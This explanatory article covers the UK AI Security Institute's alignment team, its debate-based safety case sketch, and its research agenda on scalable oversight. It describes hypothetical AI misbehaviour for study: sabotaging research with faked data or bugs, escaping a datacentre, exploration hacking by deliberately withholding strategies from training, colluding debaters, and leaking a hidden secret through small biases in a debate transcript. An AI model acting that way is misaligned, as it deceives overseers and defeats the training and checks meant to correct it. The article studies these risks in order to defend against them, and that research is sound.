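# The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and grants as a training ground for oversight researchers

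## The institute, scalable oversight and the people who brought it there

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer. By 2025 it had a small team working on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do not pursue harmful aims of their own. It also had a fund, the Alignment Project, that paid outside researchers to work on the same problem. Geoffrey Irving, who led the team's research, had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the government. In 2026 he and several colleagues left to found a nonprofit. The team first worked on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise an AI system on tasks whose results they cannot reliably judge unaided. It started with debate, a training method that Irving and two colleagues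 proposed at OpenAI in 2018, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge picks the winner.

### A research body in government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. It opened a week later, on the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Much of the institute already existed as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that ministers had spent four months building. The UK government's press release on the opening day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described the institute as the taskforce's permanent home and said that the taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, would stay on.

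*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the institute, gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It was not a regulator, and it would neither declare a model safe nor answer for a company's decision to release one. Most of the paper is about evaluation, including its main argument for a state body. It argued that outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models, and that some tests need secret knowledge only governments hold. But the government also promised research that universities and industry could not or did not take forward. Alignment theory fits that description rather well, though the paper does not mention it.

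On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and closer ties to the national security agencies. The institute would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work "won't change", which was not quite right, since the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs among the things to evaluate. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from several people, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society.

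The new name posed a different risk to alignment work, because "security" suggests human attackers and a minister could easily have read it as excluding dangers from the models themselves. But ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. The institute published a research agenda for its alignment team that May, so the renaming does not seem to have harmed this line of work.

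The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister distributed the department's functions among other ministries. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and the institute now describes itself as part of that department. Its directors in November 2026 were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

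### A task that nobody can mark

Developers teach AI systems what people want largely by asking people. Human raters compare answers and say which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer trains the system to score well with the predictor. This depends on the raters' ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. In a set of slides, *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) sketched how, when they can't, the reward that a human would predict might diverge from the actual reward somewhere above human level, while the system keeps improving at the wrong one.

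Suppose someone asks an AI how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>200</sup>, and it replies with a 59-digit number. A computer can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but there are about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> numbers to test, and even clever counting methods need about 2<sup>100</sup> steps. The overseer therefore cannot tell a correct count from a wrong one, and a training process that rewards whatever looks right will reward both.

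Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to get the grade out of a contest. The basic game runs as follows:

1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. (They may agree.)
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, on an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
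5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

In the primes example, one agent, Alice, states a total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, and the other agent, Bob, says which. Alice has to defend that count by splitting its half again, and Bob again picks the false part. After 200 halvings a single number is left, which Alice has counted as prime or not prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check that number, which is easy. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no way to win.

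The debate stays short because it follows one line of argument and ignores all the others. In the paper's holiday example, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. If Alice gives up on Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is the best place to go, because she should have opened with it. This rule makes sense for training, though not for a conversation between friends, because training aims to make the first answer as good as possible. Once training has worked, users can stop after step 2 and take the opening answer without holding a debate.

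Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, and a judge can supervise much cleverer agents. They treated the claim as an empirical one that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

They did show what kinds of question it could settle in principle. In their analysis, a computer program *H* stands in for the human. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. On its own, *H* can answer only the questions in the class P. If a powerful AI offers an answer *x* and *H* merely checks it, they can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ ("there is an *x* that *H* accepts"), which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then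 object with any *y*, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, meaning that there is an *x* that *H* accepts whatever the objection. Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE is far larger than NP. The three authors offered the result as an analogy. People are not polynomial-time programs, and no trained model plays perfectly.

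Their experimental evidence was slight. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the judge was a small image classifier that could see only a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, each revealing one pixel at a time. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, it was 48.2% and 85.2%. The gain is large, but the debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed, as they could if they were arguing in sentences.

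Debates between people were closer to the real case. In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described one in which two people who knew quantum computing argued before a judge who didn't about whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP. A debater who misdefines a term loses at once, because the opponent points to Wikipedia. A more careful liar claims that a suitable algorithm exists, and the honest debater asks to see it. The liar must then invent one, and the argument narrows until it reaches a piece of algebra that the judge can check.

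In 2019, Irving was already worried about two problems with debate. The first was whether humans are good enough judges. He guessed that debate can align much stronger systems if the judge is above some threshold, but gets nowhere or ends in disaster if the judge is below it, and that humans seem to be uncomfortably close to that threshold. His slides call this "mostly an educated guess". The second was what a judge should conclude when a debater fails to find a counterexample. For example, Alice might argue that there are no black swans because Bob would otherwise have found one. Bob's failure is good evidence only if he is a superb searcher, and the judge may be unable to tell whether he is. Experiments with human debaters later turned up a damaging version of this problem, the obfuscated argument, which is a false argument so complicated that neither side can locate its flaw.

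### From OpenAI to DeepMind

Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* records that he worked on computational physics and geometry at Pixar, Weta Digital and elsewhere, and has screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL•E*. He then co-led a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks, and moved to OpenAI.

There he led the Reflection Team, one of four safety groups in the company by 2019. The others worked on interpreting networks, robustness and forecasting how networks scale. The Reflection Team was named for its aim, to learn from human feedback what answers people would endorse "after reflection". The first step was to use plain feedback. For harder questions, Paul Christiano, Irving's colleague and co-author, had proposed amplification, in which a person breaks a question into easier ones, an AI answers those, and the person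 uses its answers to judge an answer to the original question.

Debate grew out of that idea. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had been imagining an AI that answers questions, a second module that explains the answers, and a third that explains the explanations. He thought these layers looked like "ridiculous epicycles" and would be too inefficient to compete with ordinary training. Then AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became very strong by searching through a game between two opposed players. If the second module looks for flaws in the answer and the third looks for flaws in that criticism, the stack of explanations also becomes a two-player game, a kind of game machine learning is good at.

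He also thought debate could expose biases that amplification might miss. For example, a person judging job applications may be biased by the names on them without realising it. Under amplification, that person has to think to ask "am I deciding this because of the name?", and may never do so. In a debate, the losing agent has a strong incentive to raise the question.

Not everyone at OpenAI thought that such machinery was necessary. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Irving recalled arguing at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, the third author of the debate paper and now head of Anthropic. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew. Irving expected some kind of break between human-level and superhuman systems, with no training data from beyond it.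 If good behaviour does carry over by itself, elaborate oversight is not essential.

Irving's own example came later, from DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team. His colleagues had trained Sparrow, a question-answering model, to avoid racist statements. It avoided them when asked for facts, but after some training on poetry it would write racist poems. A more capable model might have applied the rule to poems too, and one example from an old model can't settle whether it would. Irving grants that better models probably generalise better, but thinks developers rely on this more than they should.

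Work on debate moved slowly in these years. Irving had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run experiments with human debaters, but in July 2022, four years after the original paper, he said in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, "I still haven't implemented the full system, basically." The theory also had a flaw. In the prime-counting game, Bob can point to the false half only if he works out the true count, and in general the 2018 scheme required the honest side to carry out exponentially long computations. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many, and extended them to AI systems that behave randomly. All three worked at Google DeepMind.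 The paper is dated 27 November 2023, and Irving agreed to join AISI the following month.

### Leaving a laboratory for the government

In February, Hogarth (2024) announced Geoffrey Irving's appointment with some glee in *Third progress report*. A candidate for the original taskforce had once warned him that he might hire some good people but would never get someone like Irving. Irving started in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist.

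Irving gave his reasons in *Why I joined AISI* (October 2024). He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, because every known approach still needed a major conceptual or experimental step and many of the problems were years old. He thought governments could help gain time by making the risks public and helping competitors coordinate. He also thought he would be more useful in government, because few senior researchers worked close to policy, and all but one of the many people he consulted agreed. He had a personal reason too. Safety work inside a laboratory also speeds up AI, and although he believed the arguments that this was often worth it, he "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

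He went to Whitehall expecting to advise on policy rather than continue his work on debate. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026, he said he had seen the move as giving up technical safety research, because he assumed that most of the research worth doing belonged inside AI companies. "This was a bad take!" he wrote. Some work is best done in a company, such as training at full scale or anything that needs complete access to a leading model's internals. But researchers there come to treat that work as the important part, and safety teams across the industry end up with a narrow range of strategies, partly through groupthink. At the institute, he found far more room for independent work than he had expected.

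Irving had a reason to believe this, since he was about to start an independent research organisation when he wrote it, but it fits what he did at AISI. When he arrived, the institute's technical work was mostly evaluations. He helped start a team on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the institute later split that team into several by type of risk. The institute had an alignment team by the spring of 2025. Its research agenda for the team, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, named scalable oversight as the first focus.

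### Who was on the team

The AI Security Institute's publicity about hiring from industry describes the institute as a whole, so it doesn't show that this team is a group of laboratory veterans. In his 2024 report, Hogarth praised people who had left industry, naming Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, and put the staff's combined experience with frontier AI at 168 years that January. In a recruitment notice for another team, Model Transparency, the institute promised colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Even among the institute's three research directors in early 2024, only Irving came from a company; Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal were academics.

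For the alignment team, the evidence of a link to AI companies comes mainly from Irving's career. Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving wrote the team's first large paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). *Jacob Pfau*, a profile from the alignment research training programme MATS, describes Pfau as both a doctoral student at New York University and an AISI research scientist, and lists no company job. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites a 2025 post about debate theory that Simon Marshall co-wrote with Irving. No record comparable to Irving's ties Buhl, Hilton or Marshall to an AI company, but this is weaker evidence than a full CV, and one of them may well have spent time at one.

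The connections to the laboratories were through Irving's collaborators. Jonah Brown-Cohen, his co-author at DeepMind, kept writing papers on debate with him, and the safety case sketch acknowledges comments from Brown-Cohen and Barnes.

The AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* advertisement, from the middle of 2025, still described the team as new. It said the manager would look after complexity theorists, game theorists, learning theorists and machine-learning scientists. Most of those specialisms are found mainly in universities. Irving later said that AISI found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers, and that the juniors sometimes needed more experienced advice. His own time was getting scarcer. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases, but by the end he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest on other teams across the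 institute.

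## How the alignment team broke the problem into research tasks

When Irving arrived at AISI, most of his advising was on safety cases, a practice that comes from older industries with dangerous machinery. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and makers of cars and military aircraft now use it too.

Nobody could write a full safety case for AI systems much more capable than those of 2024, because too much of the science was missing. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* proposed writing sketches in the meantime. A sketch sets out the argument for one safety method in detail, with guesses where no experiment exists yet, so that other people can look for flaws. Irving led the new Safety Case Team, and the institute arranged to work on sketches with two AI companies and several research groups.

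In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explains why the institute later split the team. Companies already had defences against people who wanted a model's help with biological weapons, so the institute could attack those defences to find weaknesses. Control, which means limiting and watching an AI system so that it can do little damage even if it tries, was harder to study. No company had such measures in place when the institute began work on control, so staff built mock defences and attacked those. Irving calls alignment "subtler still".

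The institute had a reason to want alignment as well as control. Its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* says that control methods don't reliably work past a certain level of AI ability, because human auditors can no longer keep up. Hilton, who had worked at the Treasury and at 80,000 Hours, became head of alignment. In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described a new team that would write safety cases for alignment and fund other people's alignment research. The team meant to use the safety cases to decide what to fund.

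### The method

The AI Security Institute set out the plan in the alignment team's May 2025 agenda. In it, the team first criticized how researchers choose problems. Theory, experiments and engineering depend on one another in alignment, but researchers working in one area struggle to see what the others need. So they pick problems that are elegant or easy to make progress on, and neglect others that matter more.

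The team's remedy was to take a promising approach to alignment and write out the argument a developer would have to make if it relied on that approach. The team would restate each unsupported claim in the argument as a problem that specialists in an existing field could recognise, then find and pay specialists who weren't yet working on alignment to work on it. It thought the problems already known were enough to occupy ten times as many theorists. That August, Hilton posted lists of problems sorted by field, including computational complexity, learning theory, probabilistic methods and benchmark design.

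The team started with honesty because many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving someone. People could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous, and could use the system for further alignment research without worrying about sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than good values.

It also chose a kind of evidence it called an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a system has some desired property if its training has run its full course. Pfau presented this as a compromise between testing alone, which can't cover every case in advance, and a full mathematical proof that a large model never misbehaves, which looks out of reach. Researchers prove what the end point of training would be like and then collect evidence that training reached it.

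### A sketch built on debate

The team's worked example was *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, in which Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system for its own AI research. One copy of the system answers the researchers' questions and cannot run code. A second copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The researchers send the second copy a question that would take a person a week or two, such as how best to cache context for an AI agent that operates a computer. It has perhaps 12 hours and may use the machines as it likes. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre.

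The system might sabotage the research, for instance by faking data or leaving a bug in the code. It might also smuggle out malicious software or escape from the datacentre. Sabotage through the papers is the only risk the sketch covers in detail.

The whole setting has to be "low-stakes", in a sense that Paul Christiano defined in 2021. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do, and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before the company retrains it. The setting is low-stakes if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the system's total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, is then at most about ρ*k*√*T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. A training signal that is wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases adds a further loss of about ρε′*T*, which stays at about ρε′ per decision however large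 *T* gets. The company can accept that only if each mistake does little harm.

To call the system safe, the developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays that well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small once the system is at work.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't add up to unacceptable harm.

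Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a system that is sincerely mistaken counts as dishonest. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, and the agenda lists finding a better definition among its open problems.

It is hard to show that good play produces correct answers, because nobody has the correct answers to check against. Buhl and colleagues address this with an imaginary procedure called *M*, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess each line of argument. *M* would take far too long to run, but if the debate reaches the same verdicts as *M*, and *M* is nearly always right, then the debate is nearly always right too.

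Obfuscated arguments would stop debate from matching *M*, since *M* would find the hidden flaw and the debaters wouldn't. The team hoped to deal with them through prover-estimator debate, a new protocol in which one AI breaks a claim into sub-claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The protocol also assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence for stability and left its box in their diagram blank. If stability fails for some question, the protocol gives no answer rather than a false one.

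*M* could also be wrong. Human judges make systematic mistakes, and copying their judgments would copy those mistakes. A debater might change the meaning of a word from one sub-claim to the next, and judges who see only the last step of each line of argument wouldn't notice. Some true things may also be hard to argue for step by step, such as an experienced researcher's hunch about which experiment will work.

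Once the system is at work, debates continue on every answer and action, and the company retrains the system after every *k* steps so that it has the same reason to be truthful as before. The final paper gets a tougher check, in which a separately trained version of the model goes through several debates about the paper. The company uses the paper only if it passes them all.

The claim about harm then depends on how many bad actions the system takes in a run. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% are bad on average, and successful sabotage needs 100 bad actions. If the errors fall at random, a typical run has about 10 bad actions, and a run with 100 is extremely rare. But a system that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth would have the same average. According to the agenda, learning theory usually treats errors as random, whereas an advanced system might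 choose when to make them. Buhl and colleagues try to limit this danger by resetting the datacentre and continuing the training. They admit that copies of one model might coordinate across resets without exchanging messages.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* claims little for its argument as it stands. The forum version says "we aren’t confident that the holes can be patched". The paper says that some important uses of AI might be low-stakes in its sense, especially the careful use of early systems for alignment research. More dangerous uses, where one bad action could be catastrophic, would need a different argument or at least a much extended one.

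### From a gap to a research question

Exploration hacking shows how the method was supposed to work. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, but only if the model tries it. A model can therefore deliberately avoid acquiring a habit by never trying it. In a debate, for example, an AI might withhold a very strong counterargument to keep people from hearing it, and training would then never reward it for making that argument.

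This matters to the claim that training has taught the system to play well. When the scores stop improving, the developer knows that training has converged, but it may have converged to a point where both debaters are holding back. Buhl and colleagues judged exploration hacking to be the main way this could happen, though they called that judgment "mostly a hunch" and left its evidence box blank too. They described the lack of a reliable way to rule out exploration hacking as a major gap in the sketch.

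To address the gap, they then asked for an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't missing large rewards because it hasn't tried some strategies. This is an improvement on asking whether a model is scheming, which nobody has defined well, because reward is a number and researchers can ask whether the model could have earned more.

One research question is whether a second model can learn to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Researchers could have a trusted model produce many answers and keep the best one. The quality of that answer gives a rough minimum for what the model in training should be able to find. They could also freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater was already playing as well as it could, its score shouldn't fall much. But both debaters come from the same model, so the opponent may be holding back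 as well.

Learning theorists study when training can get stuck. They can prove that ordinary training efficiently reaches the lowest error if the landscape of possible errors is convex, like a single smooth bowl, but the landscapes of neural networks aren't. Pfau hoped for help from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different settings produce the same behaviour. Researchers might use it to work out how to disturb a trained network's weights to test whether its apparent best performance really is its best, though he said the field was "pretty far from such results".

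The team gave interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, a version of the problem that Irving and two colleagues had called "eliciting bad contexts". The task is to take a model that behaves well on ordinary questions and find similar questions on which it would behave badly. This requires less than a complete account of how a network works, and a solution would also help to find backdoors.

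People outside the institute have followed this chain from claim to question. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied the problem experimentally and cited the debate sketch among their reasons. But in May 2025 "well-defined" was still partly an aspiration, and the team acknowledged in its agenda that many of the listed problems were not yet concrete enough to work on.

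### An objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting much of the practice. In industries that use safety cases, engineers work on the case from the system's design until its retirement. They begin by listing the hazards, then remove what they can, reduce the rest, and record which remaining risks somebody has agreed to accept. Tests are only part of this work. Firing birds at an aircraft engine is one check among many, and the engine is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made while developing it.

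The York authors say that AI safety cases mostly defend only the decision to deploy. A developer examines a finished model, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that it is safe. This also undermines the usual reason for having safety cases, which is their record in nuclear power. That record doesn't support AI safety cases unless AI researchers bring over the methods that worked there.

A 2025 overview by Hilton, Buhl, Irving and Tomek Korbak discussed separate safety cases for parts of the process, such as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Feakins and colleagues also object to this division, arguing that the stages affect one another and that a safety case is valuable because it covers the whole.

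The debate sketch avoids some of this. Its central evidence concerns how the developer trains the system, with very little from testing a finished model. In a footnote to the forum version, Buhl and colleagues say they chose this approach partly because other industries had learned that a safety case should explain how the system works. But they take a pretrained model as given and say almost nothing about the company that runs it, beyond suggesting that outsiders might regularly check whether the company follows the rules.

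UK AISI had answered part of the objection two years earlier, in its 2024 plan. It quoted the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case and said that nobody could yet meet it for very advanced AI. The institute expected a real safety case to include evidence about the company and the setting in which people use the system. It wasn't sure how much of the formal structure suited AI, where most of the important details would depend on scientific arguments about experiments.

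This seems a fair defence of sketches as research plans, since nobody is going to switch on a dangerous system because of an incomplete diagram. The point about hazards is harder to answer. An engineer at York would start from everything that might go wrong with an AI system, whereas the alignment team started from debate and asked what it required. The team's list of problems may therefore omit even a serious danger if that danger doesn't undermine the argument for debate.

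### Correct verdicts with something hidden in them

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, challenges the step from honesty to safety. Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, carried out the research with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

In their example, an AI correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. It could prove this in many ways, but it picks evidence that also suggests somebody neglected the maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to consider. The judge hears nothing false and reaches the correct verdict, but also forms an extra belief that the AI has chosen.

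Holland and colleagues work this out for an older debate protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed in 2023. At each of *T* steps, a debater states a probability, and its opponent can challenge the number if it looks wrong. The debater knows a secret that is either +1 or −1, and it shifts every probability up by a small amount Δ in one case and down by Δ in the other. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), an honest opponent almost never has grounds for a challenge, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. Here *d* is 150 or more and grows with how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgment. The information about the secret in the transcript still grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the transcript reveals the whole secret.

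The leak is slow. Even with *d* at 150, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only when *T* is about 5.8 million. That is a very long transcript for a single yes-or-no secret, although AI agents that work for days can produce a lot of text. The estimate is rough because the theorem leaves out a constant.

Holland and colleagues also propose a partial fix, which lets the opponent complain about a steady lean over the last *W* steps even if no single number is far enough out to challenge. To catch a lean of 1/2,400 with *d* at 150, the judge has to be ready to check 256 steps. A lean half as large needs a window four times as long. With this rule, a debater that doesn't lean still wins at least three times in five when its claim is true, and one that leans by a detectable amount wins at most once in 150. But the rule catches only steady leans. A debater could lean up on odd steps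 and down on even ones, or the reverse, depending on the secret, and the check would miss it because the average lean would be close to zero.

The British team had anticipated this kind of problem. In a footnote to the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues conceded that debate might not catch statements that were true but subtly misleading. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) named the problem and proposed a possible solution. In their example, researchers ask an AI which experiments to run next. All its advice is sound, but it systematically avoids mentioning something the researchers have overlooked. One of their two formal versions of the problem concerns how many hidden bits the AI can convey through its choice among good answers, which is close to what Holland and colleagues measured.

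Their solution is another game. Bob secretly picks a test for "evil" outputs, and Alice then writes an answer. Alice wins if her answer passes the test. Bob wins if it fails and he can write a similarly good answer that passes. Because Alice doesn't know the test, her best policy is to spread her answers widely over the good ones, which leaves her little freedom to pursue a plan of her own. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one nearby that scores about as well. Under that assumption, and with unlimited computing power, at least half of Alice's answers are good.

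Half is not much, and they call it a "weak goal". A commenter objected that Bob could invert his tests, so that a model that would otherwise have behaved well would learn to be evil half the time. The reply was that truly harmful aims are hard to satisfy together without the answers looking bad, so Bob's tests would mostly hurt a model that had such aims. The two didn't settle the question. An experiment could help by training a model to write code with security holes, then training it on the game and checking whether the holes go away. The game is still a research proposal, and its only answer to the Australian objection is that the team had already listed the problem.

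### Whether the pieces can be solved separately

According to the agenda, most of the team's problems were "parallelizable and modular", and a specialist could work on one without understanding the whole safety case. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) collects six posts from that spring, several of which deal with one gap each. Pfau also thought that another method of scalable oversight could replace debate and most of the problems would remain. A forum commenter who didn't expect debate to succeed agreed that work on some of them would be useful anyway. Irving replied that the exercise had made him think exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than he had supposed. He found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable.

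The team's own papers give reasons to doubt that the pieces are so independent. More exploration helps only if the reward is right. If human judges reward wrong answers, a model that explores thoroughly will find more ways to please them. Prover-estimator debate was meant to stop obfuscated arguments, but unlike some older protocols, it doesn't stop debaters from changing the meaning of a word between sub-claims. Pfau and Irving warn that their game for unexploitable search might make exploration hacking worse, because Alice and Bob could collude if they shared bad aims. A solution to one problem can weaken the solution to another, so someone has to keep making sure the solutions work together.

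Human judgment is the hardest part of the problem to separate. Irving assumes that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, and frames the task as designing a debate that reports uncertainty whenever those errors could change the answer. Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, doubted that this went far enough. In his view, AI systems may raise questions that no one has thought about before, and people need a long time to do philosophy well, if they manage it at all.

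Irving compared this to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at high speeds but useful as long as one knows where it stops working. Debaters could decline to answer a question by saying that it lay beyond the range of what people understand. People then couldn't use everything the AI knows, which Irving admitted is acceptable only if they don't need the missing answers to keep up with competitors. So even a narrow-looking question about judges depends on the circumstances in which people use the system.

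If debate turns out not to work, theorems about the details of prover-estimator debate would lose most of their value for alignment, though they might still interest complexity theorists. Ways of detecting exploration hacking and better methods for collecting human judgments would remain useful to anyone who trains models by reinforcement learning. More of the research would lose value if developers cannot get alignment by rewarding the right behaviour and then checking that training has worked, because nearly all the problems assume they can. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* describes real uncertainty about "the basic character of the problem", and Irving wrote in 2026 that no single bet on alignment was all that likely to succeed.

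The team had left itself room to change course. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published a day before the team's own agenda, said that it expected to move beyond asymptotic guarantees as better ideas appeared. Outside specialists don't automatically change course with the team. A complexity theorist can work on stability without following the rest of the safety case, which makes it much easier to recruit one, but the theorist may not learn until late that the case no longer needs the theorem.

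## The team's own work on debate theory

The alignment team's theory of debate grew out of a problem with debates between people, which Beth Barnes reported in 2020 after running such debates at OpenAI. Two debaters argued about the answer to a physics question, and the judge did not know the answer because they had not seen the question's context. Irving described the work to 80,000 Hours as a quick cycle in which Barnes looked for tricks that let the dishonest debater win, changed the rules to stop them, and tried again.

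In the same period Barnes and Christiano devised a rule called cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy hasn't seen what came later, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in theory this extends the problems debate can solve beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

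Barnes could not find a way to counter one trick. The dishonest debater gave a long argument with many plausible-sounding parts and a false conclusion, and neither debater knew which part was wrong. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that an opponent who really knew of a mistake would point to it.

The judge has no good way to rule on this. If the liar wins, debaters learn to make their arguments as tangled as possible. If the objector wins, anyone can defeat a true but complicated argument by saying it must be wrong somewhere.

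### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it isn't, it has a factor between 2 and 89. Alice says there is no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. Bob challenges the second half, and Alice splits it again. After a few more rounds, the judge divides 8,051 by 83 and gets 97, so Alice correctly loses.

Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice again says there is no factor in the lower half of the range and none in the upper half. Bob knows one of these statements is false but has to guess which. To reach the factor, he would have to guess right about 1,000 times in a row.

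The original question was easy, since both debaters knew the answer. Alice made it hard by the way she split it up. The 2018 version of debate avoided the problem only by assuming that Bob could carry out any calculation, however long.

Irving thinks other kinds of scalable oversight, including amplification and methods in which a model criticises its own answers, have a good chance of meeting the same obstacle. A model could be better at finding evidence for a claim than against it, and training would then reward it for arguing in the claim's favour. Irving has also complained that most later experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. If he is right, their failure to find the problem is weak evidence that it has gone away.

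### Writing the whole argument down

The doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras worked out at DeepMind avoids this problem by making Alice write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could judge. She can't just say "no factors in this half". Bob can check as many steps as Alice can write, so he finds a bad one and the judge looks at that step. In the factoring example, Alice would have to write out some 10<sup>300</sup> divisions, so she can't make the argument. The honest side can write out the standard test because it is short.

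Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A developer can't pay lawyers to read every draft a model produces in training. Under the new scheme, human raters would see the same small number of sentences from each contract, however long it was.

Their simplest theorem covers people who always give the same answer to the same question. If a computation takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, the debaters need time proportional to about *T* log *T* and the judge needs about *S* log *T*. The number of questions a human must answer stays constant as *T* grows. They then extended the result to people whose answers vary, and wrote the main theorem for that case in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. After training, the two models still debate, but without the human answering questions, and the user trusts Alice's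 answer unless Bob finds a flaw.

However, the theorems apply only to questions with an argument that Alice can write out in full and that a careful, patient human could check from beginning to end. These are the problems in the complexity class NP, or its randomised version MA, when the checking program can also consult human judgment. For a large software change, Alice would need documentation complete enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Requiring a complete argument loses the 2018 game's shortcut of going straight to the disputed point.

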